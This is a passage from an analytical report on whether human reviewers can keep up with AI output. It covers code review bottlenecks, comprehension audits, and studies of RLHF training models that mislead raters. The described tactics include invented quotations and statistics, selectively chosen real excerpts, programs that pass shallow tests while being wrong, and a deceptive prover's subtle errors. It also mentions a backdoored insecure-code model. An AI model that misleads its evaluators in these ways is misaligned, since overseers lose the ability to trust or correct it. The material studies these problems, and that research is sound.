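A person who could find an error, alone or with an AI critic's help, still has to look for it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. They write about AI companies, several of which report that AI produces at least three-quarters of their new code. In their view, approval means nothing if the person who gives it does not understand the work.

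The reviewers in this argument are mostly engineers, not contractors who rate answers. An AI developer decides how many answers each contractor receives, so a more productive model doesn't necessarily increase their workload. But engineers have to review whatever their colleagues' AI systems produce. Like raters, they judge whether a model's output is right before anyone relies on it.

### More code in the same number of hours

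*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) says that reviewers used to keep up because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run code with little supervision, have ended that advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but reviewers still have to read the extra code.

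Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour a day reading every change that reached her, and caught 80% of the faulty ones. With eight times as much code and the same hour, she can read one-eighth of it. If she approves the rest unread, she catches 10% of the faulty changes, and her false-approval rate rises from 20% to 90%, although she reads code as well as ever. If she instead chooses to read the eighth that looks riskiest, and it contains half of the faulty changes, she catches 40%.

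Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as its model Claude writes it. Later in the article they quote, Anthropic says this has already begun. OpenAI describes a similar experience with its coding agent, Codex. As Codex produced more, people's capacity to check quality became the bottleneck, so the engineers handed almost all review to other agents. People may review a pull request (a proposed change to shared code), but they don't have to.

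A review bottleneck suggests that people are still reading, because if they had stopped, the queue would disappear and faults would pass unnoticed. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) summarises a Harvard study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who found that reviewing and merging a pull request took 10.48 days on average after firms adopted AI, up from 7.03. Reviewers also wrote 35% more comments per pull request. Longer pull requests do not explain these increases, since developers wrote about 30% more lines across 23% more pull requests, making each one only about 6% longer. The latest version of the study covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Reviewers at these firms seem to have kept reading but fallen behind, although Bodkin and colleagues found fewer human comments per line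 in open-source AI projects.

Even when people read AI-written code, they may not understand it as well as human-written code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, and the answers don't show whether the others lacked time or found the code harder to follow.

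### Bainbridge's ironies

Industrial psychologists met the same problem in control rooms. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes operators who watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. Their skills fade without practice, yet they need more skill than normal when they take over, because something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge noted a concern that the operators of the time relied on skills they had gained by running plants by hand, which later generations would not have. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

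Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her argument is also partly about understanding. Companies install a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, then ask a person to check its decisions. She called this "an impossible task", because the operator can only judge whether the decisions seem broadly acceptable. That difficulty would remain even if the computer made one decision a day, so it supports the view that raters will fall behind however few answers they check.

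Code, unlike a chemical process, can wait until a reviewer has time for it, so reviewers run short of time only if their employer wants to release code faster than they can read it. Bainbridge's remedies carry over more easily. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even when this is less efficient.

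### Learning with an AI assistant

Researchers can test Bainbridge's claim that working knowledge develops only through use by studying programmers. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week and had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. The others had the instructions and could search the web. Both groups then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and the ideas behind the library.

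The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, and if AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred such experiments. Shen and Tamkin also report the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

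The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that AI help harms code reading in particular. They plausibly explain the debugging result by noting that the typical participant without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them, while the typical participant with AI ran into one.

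Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin sorted the twelve participants who relied on it to write or debug their code into three groups, which averaged between 24% and 39%. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. But the participants chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

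Other experiments conflict on the overall effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42. In both cases, people who had sought explanations or hints did better than those who had asked for finished text or solutions.

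Shen and Tamkin measured what people failed to learn in about an hour, not the fading of old skills that worried Bainbridge. Of their 52 participants, 29 had at least seven years of coding experience, though Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior. The experiment suggests that engineers who let AI write code with an unfamiliar library will be worse at debugging that code later. It does not test whether experienced reviewers lose the ability to review.

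### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing directly whether people understand the work they approve. Auditors, preferably independent ones who spend months inside the company, choose a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains a model. They study it first, then tell the people responsible too late for them to cram. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, the contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.

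At least one contributor must be able to explain each important aspect, and must have understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows. If the team fails to meet this standard, it must stop developing the contribution, and the company must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including releases for internal testing, until the team closes the gap. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything and must reverse the affected releases. Individuals face no penalty, which should reduce the temptation to cheat.

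Auditors do not count errors of scientific judgment as failures of comprehension, so a team that thoroughly understands a flawed experiment can pass. The audits therefore test whether a team understands the work, which good review requires, but not whether reviewers catch errors. Bodkin and colleagues also acknowledge that the method is untried.

### How many audits are enough

Auditors cannot examine everything, so they take a sample. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail an audit. If the auditors choose at random, each audit ends in a pass with probability 1 − f, and n audits all end in a pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance c of finding at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, and solving for n gives

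n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − f).

For a 99% chance of detection, auditors need 90 audits if the failure rate is 5% (n = 89.8) and 17 if it is 25% (n = 16.01). The last column of the table gives the results if auditors recognise only half of the failures they examine, with f/2 in place of f.

| Failure rate | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection | Audits for 99% detection if auditors miss half |
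|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 182 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 | 90 |
| 25% | 9 | 17 | 35 |

For a pilot, Bodkin and colleagues estimate that two full-time auditors could complete 22 audits in about three months. At that pace the pair could easily do 17 audits a quarter, but 90 would take about eight auditors.

The number of audits needed depends heavily on how the auditors choose contributions. If warning signs, such as a lack of human comments, make a contribution that would fail twice as likely to be chosen as one that would pass, the number falls from 90 to 47. If teams can steer auditors towards their best work, so that a failing contribution is half as likely to be chosen as a passing one, it rises to 178. The audits also have to be spread across randomly chosen teams. Suppose a quarter of teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of it. Then 17 audits of 17 different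 teams have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but 17 audits of only four teams have a 68% chance.

An auditor can also fail a team that understands its work. If this happens in 2% of audits, 90 audits of a company whose teams all understand their work have an 84% chance of producing at least one failure. A single failure would then be weak evidence about the company, yet it would stop work. In the pilot, Bodkin and colleagues want two auditors to grade separately and agree at least 90% of the time. As with raters, both auditors could still make the same mistake, such as taking a fluent speaker for a knowledgeable one. A better check would include some teams whose understanding the organisers already knew.

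Even if all 22 audits in the pilot ended in a pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13% (at 95% confidence). Audits also leave most failures in place. At a company where 50 of 1,000 contributions would fail, 90 random audits would find four or five. The other 45 or so would improve only if the teams responsible read more carefully because they might be audited next. Bodkin and colleagues expect some such effect, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more thoroughly.

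### What follows if attention is the limit

The clearest way to separate this view from its rivals is to have reviewers recheck work in which they missed errors. If attention was the problem, they should find most of the errors when they have a free afternoon and only one piece of work to check. Those who expect raters' understanding to fall behind predict that the reviewers would still miss many, and would miss more with each stronger model. If attention is the limit, reviewers should also miss more errors when a model's output doubles, even if the model has not changed.

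People who think checking can keep up would hand much of the extra reading to AI. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which its engineers had missed. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review cannot replace human understanding until someone shows that it is adequate. AI review also creates work. Anthropic reports that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and that the bottleneck in cyber defence moved from finding flaws to patching them.

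In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) no longer thinks people need to read every line and would let agents do some of the reviewing, but he wants a person to own the decision to release each change. Comprehension audits would also require that person to explain the change. A company that can generate eight times as much code as before but understand only three times as much would have to hold back the code it doesn't understand. Bodkin and colleagues therefore expect competitors to be tempted to weaken the audits, and would eventually like regulators to require them.

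## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

The prediction that raters will fall behind rests partly on the idea that training on approval rewards convincing mistakes. Wen and colleagues tested this in a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They compared how often human raters approved a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF, and found a large rise on two kinds of task. A year later, three other researchers argued that faults in the training code may explain much of the result. They questioned how the models became misleading but did not dispute the raters' verdicts.

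### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task came from QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long passages. Each question has four answers, but the team kept only the correct one and the wrong one with the most votes from earlier readers. The model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. The second task came from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program, and the team counted it as correct only if it passed every test.

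Both starting models had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which was small even in 2024. For the reading questions, the team trained Meta's Llama 2 to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier study of debate. For programming, they trained a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to imitate the reference solutions in APPS.

They then applied RLHF in three settings, each with a different reward. The first used the reading task and a reward model trained to predict the verdicts of people who, in an earlier study, had judged answers and arguments without a time limit. The second used the same task but a general reward model, trained on 38,716 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a request, see answers from two models and pick the better one.

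The third setting was programming, for which the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters mostly checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The team therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' later verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two raters' verdicts and 0.49 between true correctness and raters' verdicts. The reward therefore approximated a hurried rater's judgment fairly well, but the training did not use human preferences directly.

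### The raters and their pay

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance platform Upwork for the reading task, and 20 students of computer science or electronic engineering for the programming task. Each first judged ten practice items. The team dropped anyone who did very badly, agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or seemed to paste in answers from ChatGPT. This left 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 programmers.

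The team drew 250 questions for each task. Readers saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. Programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Raters stated their confidence that the output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The team counted anything above 50% as approval, so an unsure rater counted as not approving.

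Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The programmers' pay also depended on how confident they claimed to be:

| Programmer's stated confidence in the verdict | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

A programmer with an even chance of being right would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". Claiming certainty earns the most on average for anyone whose chance of being right exceeds one in six. The scheme doesn't favour approving over rejecting, so it gives no reason to expect a bias towards the trained model. But it does push raters away from "unsure", as the team intended, and the team warns against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities.

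### What changed after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False-approval rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Raters whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Approval rose in all three settings, but correctness barely improved in any of them. The paper's summary gives the rise in false approvals as 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These are percentage points, so in relative terms raters approved about 60% more wrong answers than before.

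The comparison is strong for the reading task because the false-approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the rise. Each question has two options, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, and only its argument for that answer can have changed. In programming, two wrong programs can fail in different ways, so the selection effect described earlier may explain part of the rise.

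The evaluation error rates also show how little the raters' approval still had to do with correctness. On the reading task, the model chose the correct option about half the time both before and after training. When exactly half of the answers are correct, the approval gap follows from the evaluation error rate e:

approval gap = 1 − 2e.

The gap shrank from about 18 points to about 4 with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, it fell from about 14 points to about minus 17, low enough for training on these verdicts to favour wrong answers.

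The false-approval rates are based on fairly small samples. For 200 of the 250 questions, the team chose equal numbers of cases in which both models were right and both were wrong, leaving about 100 questions for each false-approval rate. If each question counts as one independent judgement, the 24-point rise could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 38 points, and the 18-point rise in programming from 5 to 32. The same starting model scored 41.0% in one reading comparison and 46.7% in the other, a rough indication of how much the choice of questions matters. Comparing each rater's errors on the two models gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading settings and 0.049 for programming, which had only ten raters. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the reading results, but it is a more plausible explanation for the programming result.

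There was no sign that raters made less effort with the trained model. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (an average of 558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Time and tests are imperfect measures of attention, however.

Wen and colleagues also trained a control model that earned a reward only for choosing the right option or passing every test. Raters judged its answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose slightly or fell, and false approvals increased much less than they had with the other rewards. On the reading task, raters often chose "unsure", because nothing in the reward encouraged the model to argue well. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. The control suggests that the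 imperfect rewards caused the harm, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers misled people

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. The starting model's made-up quotations were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. In one case on open-access publishing, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic figures, and a rater agreed because the "statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its choice. These are harder to catch than inventions because a rater who checks the passage will find them there.

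Training also made the arguments more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which raters noticed easily. After training, it kept to one side. Its reasoning errors also became harder to see, such as citing a cause that did not quite produce the claimed effect.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, usually three to five of them, while the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. This happened even when the trained model's program was worse. In one pair, the rater rejected the starting model's program, which passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, and approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%. The model had not received the raters' tests during training, but it seems to have learned what simple tests have in common.

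The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small named parts that each do one job) and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the programs passed. The model also made fewer of the mistakes that raters look for first. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk could give change to a queue of customers. The starting model's program looked back at earlier customers without checking that there were any, and a rater spotted the mistake at once. The trained model's program included the check and passed five tests, but was still wrong.

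After the model was trained, readers more often said they were 100% certain of wrong answers. Programmers mostly moved to 75% certainty, although their pay favoured claiming 100%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the programmers knew how hard it is to be sure that a program has no bugs.

### Intended and unintended misleading behaviour

Wen and colleagues presented the experiment as different in kind from earlier research on misleading AI. They distinguish "intended sophistry", which researchers bring about with unusual prompts, training data or rewards, from "unintended sophistry", which results from ordinary training not designed to produce it. The terms refer to the researchers' intentions, not to whether a model means to deceive.

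Their examples of the first kind include a model instructed to deceive people, a model trained to write insecure code when a certain trigger appeared, and a model trained on rewards deliberately made exploitable. Such experiments can show what misleading models would be like, but not that normal development produces them. Other researchers had already documented unintended failures of reward, such as a boat in a video game that circled and hit the same target again and again, but that failure was obvious and misled no one. Wen and colleagues claimed to be the first to show behaviour that was both unintended and misleading to real people.

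Wen's team also argued that methods which catch deliberately built deception may fail on deception that arises by itself. Earlier researchers had trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the model with the insecure-code trigger. The probe rated a faulty program as more suspicious than a sound one 99.3% of the time. When Wen's team tried a similar method on their own trained models, it did little better than guessing.

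Another possible reason for the difference is that the model with the trigger, which had learned two ways of writing code, had an internal signal of which one it was using. A model with no information about whether its answer is right has no such signal for a probe to detect. Faults later found in the training make this explanation more plausible.

### What the reanalysis found in the code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) originally wanted to extend the experiment by replacing human feedback with AI feedback. They re-ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and saw the published pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, A or B, in about 98% of answers. The starting model in the original code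 already answered B 88.5% of the time, which Wen's team had not known.

The explanation they found was that the code cut off each story after 482 tokens, while the average passage has about 5,000. Llama 2 can take in at most 4,096 tokens, so some stories had to be shortened, but by much less. Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough to determine the answer. It answered no for 86% to 88% of questions.

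This was a strict test, because GPT-4o had to say whether the shortened story settled the answer unambiguously. A model might still do better than chance on some of the questions that the story didn't settle, for instance by learning which of two options tends to sound like a correct answer. The control trained on true correctness also suggests this, since its accuracy improved, presumably with the same shortened stories. Still, a model in this position can gain little by reading carefully, and more by choosing a letter and defending it well.

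The reward model was in an even worse position because it received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. It could learn what approved arguments sounded like, but it could not check any of them. Wen told the critics that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues replied that those judges had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine and, in some versions of the study, a second adviser arguing for the opposite answer. The reward models in the disputed experiment had neither, so an invented quotation carried no penalty.

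The critics say that the paper never mentions these limits, which is nearly right. An appendix lists each model's inputs, and the entry for the task-specific reward model omits the story. But so does the entry for the model in training, which did receive the beginning of the story, so a reader could not have worked out from the list what each model actually received.

The programming task cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which affected 30–35% of the problems, and limited each program to the same length. The limit on program length may have favoured dense code, which would help explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read. The critics themselves would be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the effect in programming, where about two-thirds of the descriptions were complete.

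### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the reading task setup with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, which required Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a newer model that can take in much longer texts. They now prompted the model to reason before answering, where it had previously answered first and justified the answer afterwards, and they instructed the reward model to distrust quotations that did not match the story.

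After these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it went from about 52% to about 50%. Recorded accuracy during training started at only 36%. With two answer options, a score that far below 50% suggests that some early responses contained no usable answer, and the critics did find that the model sometimes ran out of space before answering. Part of the recorded gain therefore came from learning the format, but the gain above 50% cannot have.

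They did not repair the other two settings, the task-specific reward model and the programming task, and they did not have people judge the new model's answers. They cite limited computing power, since each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They consider the missing human study less important because they think a model broadly has to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people.

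However, the reanalysis uses a narrower measure than the original. It looks for "reward hacking", which usually means earning a higher reward without doing the task better, but counts only cases where reward rises while accuracy falls. The original's central finding was about false approvals, which can increase even while accuracy improves. The corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and its prompt told it to be clear and persuasive. Nobody knows whether raters would approve those errors more often than the starting model's errors.

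The corrected run is good evidence that RLHF can improve accuracy on this task, but it doesn't show whether the model's remaining errors are more convincing. Even if they are, people could be better off with the corrected model, as in the earlier comparison of models A and B.

### The run that kept the short stories

Because the corrected run changed several things at once, Chandna and colleagues added another run. They kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories and again withheld the story from the reward model.

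| Run | Model | Story | Order of output | Accuracy after training | Reward up, accuracy down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | Llama 2 | Cut short; none for the reward model | Answer first | About 50% | Yes |
| Short stories restored | Llama 3.1 | Cut short; none for the reward model | Reasoning first | Little better than chance | No |
| Corrected | Llama 3.1 | Complete for both | Reasoning first | 72% | No |

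The last two rows differ only in how much of the story was available, and accuracy differs by about 20 points, so the missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly. This matters for the original paper's claim that approval rose without any improvement in the task, because the shortened stories had made improvement very difficult.

The first two rows fit the critics' explanation less well. Both involved short stories and an uninformed reward model, but reward hacking, as the critics define it, appeared only in the first, so those two conditions were not enough to produce it. Either the older model or the older prompts must also have contributed, but the critics didn't test these separately. They do say that either explanation would make the original result look fragile, since it would depend on one model or on details of the prompts. But their summary also says that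 the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing information, which their own run contradicts. At most, the missing information was a necessary part of the cause.

The first two rows may also differ less than they appear to. In the original, accuracy fell by only about two points, from just above chance to chance, and in the second row it stayed near chance. By the critics' definition, only the first is reward hacking. Wen and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a model exploits its reward if the reward rises considerably and correctness does not. The second run would also meet that definition if its reward rose substantially, since the model's answers hardly improved.

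Neither accuracy nor reward measures how the arguments changed, which is what matters for the raters. A model that guesses at random can write a clumsy or a polished defence of its guess. Raters would have to read the arguments from all of these runs to show whether the newer model and prompts removed the misleading behaviour or only the small fall in accuracy.

### The reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team sees the short texts and limited information as deliberate features of a realistic set-up. In a written reply to an earlier version of the criticism, the team said it had not prompted the model to deceive people, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded it for deceiving anyone. If a reward that a model can exploit were enough to make misleading behaviour intentional, the team argued, then training on any model of human preferences would count as intentional. The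 team also pointed out that the reward model and the raters had different weaknesses, so nobody had aimed for the behaviour that fooled the raters.

This last argument is somewhat persuasive. Unlike the reward model, the raters had the whole passage and could check a quotation if they had time. An argument that fools a judge without the passage may not fool a reader who has it, but these arguments often fooled the raters.

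Wen's team defended the realism of their setup by arguing that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long inputs even if the largest laboratories can. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a rater who has no time to check a long article. This defence works better for the reward model than for the shortened stories. People often rate answers without the evidence needed to check them, but it is much harder to see why a developer would train a model to answer questions about documents while removing nine-tenths of each one. Any test of accuracy would have shown that the model was guessing, although a developer who tracked only approval would have seen steady progress.

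The reply also describes the study as a "model organism", meaning a model deliberately built to have a problem so that researchers can study it. The term fits the experiment well but not the paper, which says that the behaviour emerged from "standard, innocuous practices" and contrasts its approach with work that used purposely flawed rewards. A reader who commented on the exchange had evidently not taken the study for a model organism, and noted that other papers cite it as a natural example of misaligned behaviour. Wen's team answered the general point by saying that intentionality is a spectrum and that where to draw the line is open to debate.

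### How much of the result survives

The better supported of the two claims is that these models misled raters more often after training than before. This claim holds in all three settings, and most individual raters got worse in each. Neither laziness nor harder questions explains the reading results. Critics found faults in how the models learned, but those faults do not change what the raters saw or how often they were wrong. The study used a modest number of questions and gave raters little time, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is much less so, particularly for reading.

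The experiment does not establish the second claim, that ordinary preference training would do the same. In the two reading settings, the model could rarely find the correct answer and the reward model could never check it, so training could reward little except persuasion. The result is evidence about similar situations, such as when a model lacks the knowledge to answer and the people judging it have no way to find out. It is much weaker evidence about training in which correct answers are available and some of them can be recognised and rewarded. In the one setting where the critics restored the missing text, the model learned to answer correctly more often.

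The programming result holds up better against the criticism, but it is only indirect evidence about training on raters' preferences, because the model was rewarded for passing two easy tests, with no human preferences involved. The result shows that a model trained to pass a shallow check can also pass the similar checks that people improvise while failing more thorough ones, which is worrying for anyone who reviews programs by trying a few inputs.

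Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, as in OpenAI's experience with flattery. They regard the feedback of paid annotators as importantly different, which may be right, since annotators can have instructions, training and time. But the experiment's general reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, whose voters are also ordinary users. Wen and colleagues describe these voters as untrained and anonymous people who may spend only a minute on a judgement. The run that Chandna and colleagues repaired was therefore closer to user feedback than to annotator feedback, and even there accuracy improved once the story was complete.

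Later work bears on the question only indirectly. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes an experiment in which RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score by 48%, to more than 80%. In simulated shopping conversations, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims, and true statements that create a false impression. This agrees with the idea that training on satisfaction increases misleading language, but the experiment did not measure whether people approved more wrong answers. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, speculates that current models have a fairly general tendency to seem successful, sometimes at the expense of other objectives, without any coherent plan to deceive. The post is an informed opinion and does not include measurements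 of raters.

Nobody appears to have repeated the human study on models trained without the faults. Doing so would not require a large laboratory, since the original took about 150 hours of raters' time and the corrected training run took three days on eight processors. The main difficulty is that a better model leaves fewer errors to judge. Because the corrected model was wrong on 28% of questions, researchers would need at least 360 questions to find 100 that it got wrong, and more if the starting model had to be wrong on them too. Raters could then judge the arguments from before and after the corrected training, under the same three-minute limit, to see whether the false-approval rate rises again.

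## Do more capable models make errors that are harder to spot?

Wen and colleagues kept their models the same size and changed what they rewarded. But developers can also improve a model without training it on raters' approval, by making it larger or rewarding it only for correct answers. If raters also judge such a model less accurately, better rewards alone will not solve the problem.

### Training for correct answers alone

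Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. A program rewarded the model only when its final answer matched the known one, without any human ratings. The model solved many more problems, but its written solutions grew longer as it worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training they became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

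The team then asked 75 contractors to judge solutions the model had written before training and at two later stages. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution, without a calculator or scratch paper, and each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect ones. The team excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on less optimised ones. They also worked more slowly, and their accuracy fell most on problems the model could not solve reliably.

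This is a large effect. As a hypothetical example, if contractors misjudged 15% of solutions at first and 30% later, the approval gap would shrink from 70 points to 40. But the errors include correct solutions that contractors rejected, so false approvals may not have doubled.

Some of those rejections may have been reasonable. The team counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, but it told the contractors to judge the whole solution, so a contractor who rejected garbled reasoning that ended in the right number would be marked wrong. The contractors also had to guess when time ran out. Raters who could send back an unreadable solution, as the commenter suggested to Wentworth, would avoid many of these errors.

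The same kind of reward did comparatively little harm in Wen and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the programmers there had more time and could run the code.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues also tried to keep the solutions easy to check. They trained the large model, which they called the prover, together with a much smaller model, the verifier, which had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. The training ran in rounds:

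1. The verifier receives solutions that the team has labelled correct or incorrect, in equal numbers, and learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or deceptive. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the deceptive role, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
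3. The team adds the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that fooled the verifier once should stop working.

The exact reward depends on V′, the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for the same problem and role:

- V′, if the score is above average and the solution suits the role
- −V′, if the score is above average but the solution does not suit the role
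- −1, if the score is average or lower.

A correct solution that the verifier rates as unconvincing therefore loses the helpful prover a full point, while a wrong solution with V′ = 0.5 loses it only half a point. The team also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well, probably because the helpful and deceptive solutions soon developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

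Over the rounds of training, the helpful prover solved more problems, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training. However, OpenAI says this method achieved only half the improvement that came from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

Whether it is worth giving up some accuracy to make answers easier to check depends on how people use the ratings. Suppose, with invented figures, that training for correctness alone raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 90%, while training it to be checkable as well raises it only to 70%. Raters approve 70% of the first model's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, compared with 85% and 15% for the checkable model. Then 4.5% of the first model's approved answers are wrong, compared with 7% of the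 checkable model's. Someone who only wants correct answers would do better with the first model. A developer who trains on raters' verdicts would prefer the checkable one, because raters' approval rates for its correct and wrong answers differ by 70 points instead of 40.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding the tax by training one model only for correctness, then training a second to translate the first model's solutions into a form that is easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar split.

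The deceptive prover provides more direct evidence on whether errors become harder to spot. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single small flaw. In one, two flatmates need paint for 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution's only mistake is to calculate 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three.

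Contractors became less accurate on the deceptive solutions from round to round, but this was a pilot study with only ten people. They judged the rounds in order over a month, so the team suspects that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue is more likely to have caused a false decline, since learning would normally have made the contractors more accurate.

The size of the verifier also mattered. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and produced weak, repetitive solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the solutions were again hard to read. The team could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause, but suspected that a verifier can be too weak for the model it checks. Developers could enlarge the verifier as their models grow, but it might then become a poorer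 stand-in for a person.

The method also needs a known correct answer for every training problem. Grade-school mathematics has such answers, but raters matter most on tasks without them. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that the habit of writing checkable solutions would carry over to those tasks, but they did not test this.

### Estimating success from the gap in ability

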